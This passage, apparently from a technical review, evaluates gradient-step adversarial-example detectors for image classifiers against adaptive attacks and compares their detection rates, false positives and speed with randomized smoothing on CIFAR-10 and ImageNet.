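Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detectors. The lemma limits the wrong label's margin, so their attack used 100 steps to make that margin as large as possible within the budget. On CIFAR-10, both detectors still caught every successful attack. On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, the detection rate fell to 87.4% with the basic detector and 99.0% with the centroid detector. Across all ImageNet budgets, the attack fooled the classifier and escaped detection on at most 2.8% of images with the basic detector and 0.9% with the centroid detector.

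The percentage of certified attacks fell much more. For the basic detector on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, it dropped from 76.4% to 9.0%, although the detection rate stayed at 100%. This drop shows that the guarantee does not cover all attacks equally. Zhang and colleagues raised the certified percentage to 98.0% by estimating L from several searches and keeping the largest value. Against ordinary attacks, this estimate added at most 7.3 percentage points to the false positive rate. It also roughly doubles the detector's running time.

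The basic detector raises an alarm only if its ten-step search finds another label, but their attack did not include that search in its objective. A large margin may help make the search fail, but an attacker could also look directly for an image where it fails. Tramèr and colleagues defeated the earlier detector of Yu and colleagues, which also counted gradient steps to another label, by looking for images that passed its tests. The low evasion rates are therefore encouraging but may not show the worst case.

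### The comparison with smoothing

Speed is the main practical advantage of the new detectors. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* identifies slow prediction and certification as smoothing's main weakness. Zhang and colleagues compared the detectors' speed on one graphics processor. For an ImageNet image, the basic detector took 0.19 seconds and the centroid detector 0.42 seconds, while a smoothing detector with 576 votes took 3.76 seconds. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding times were 0.07, 0.15 and 0.44 seconds.

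The accuracy comparison is less fair to smoothing. The smoothing detector flagged inputs with a certified radius below ε. At σ = 0.25 and the usual error rate of 0.1%, a certificate from 512 votes can reach a radius of at most about 0.55. The detector therefore had to flag every image when ε was 0.6 or more, and its false positive rate on ImageNet was indeed 100% in that range.

By the derivation above, the smoothing detector needs to flag only radii below ε/2 to protect the clean inputs it accepts. At ε = 1.0 on ImageNet, its false positive rate would then be the 51% measured at 0.5, close to the centroid detector's 53.5%. That estimate is rough, since the rate measured at 0.4 was higher, at 68%. Training the network on noisy images also cut the smoothing detector's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.3 from 96% to 44%, compared with 35% for the centroid detector on the same noise-trained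 network.

The smoothing detector also missed many attacks, catching only 53% on the ordinary VGG16 at ε = 0.1. These misses are consistent with the theorem, because the attacks targeted the base classifier f, while the certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier g. The smoothed classifier may still have labeled those images correctly.
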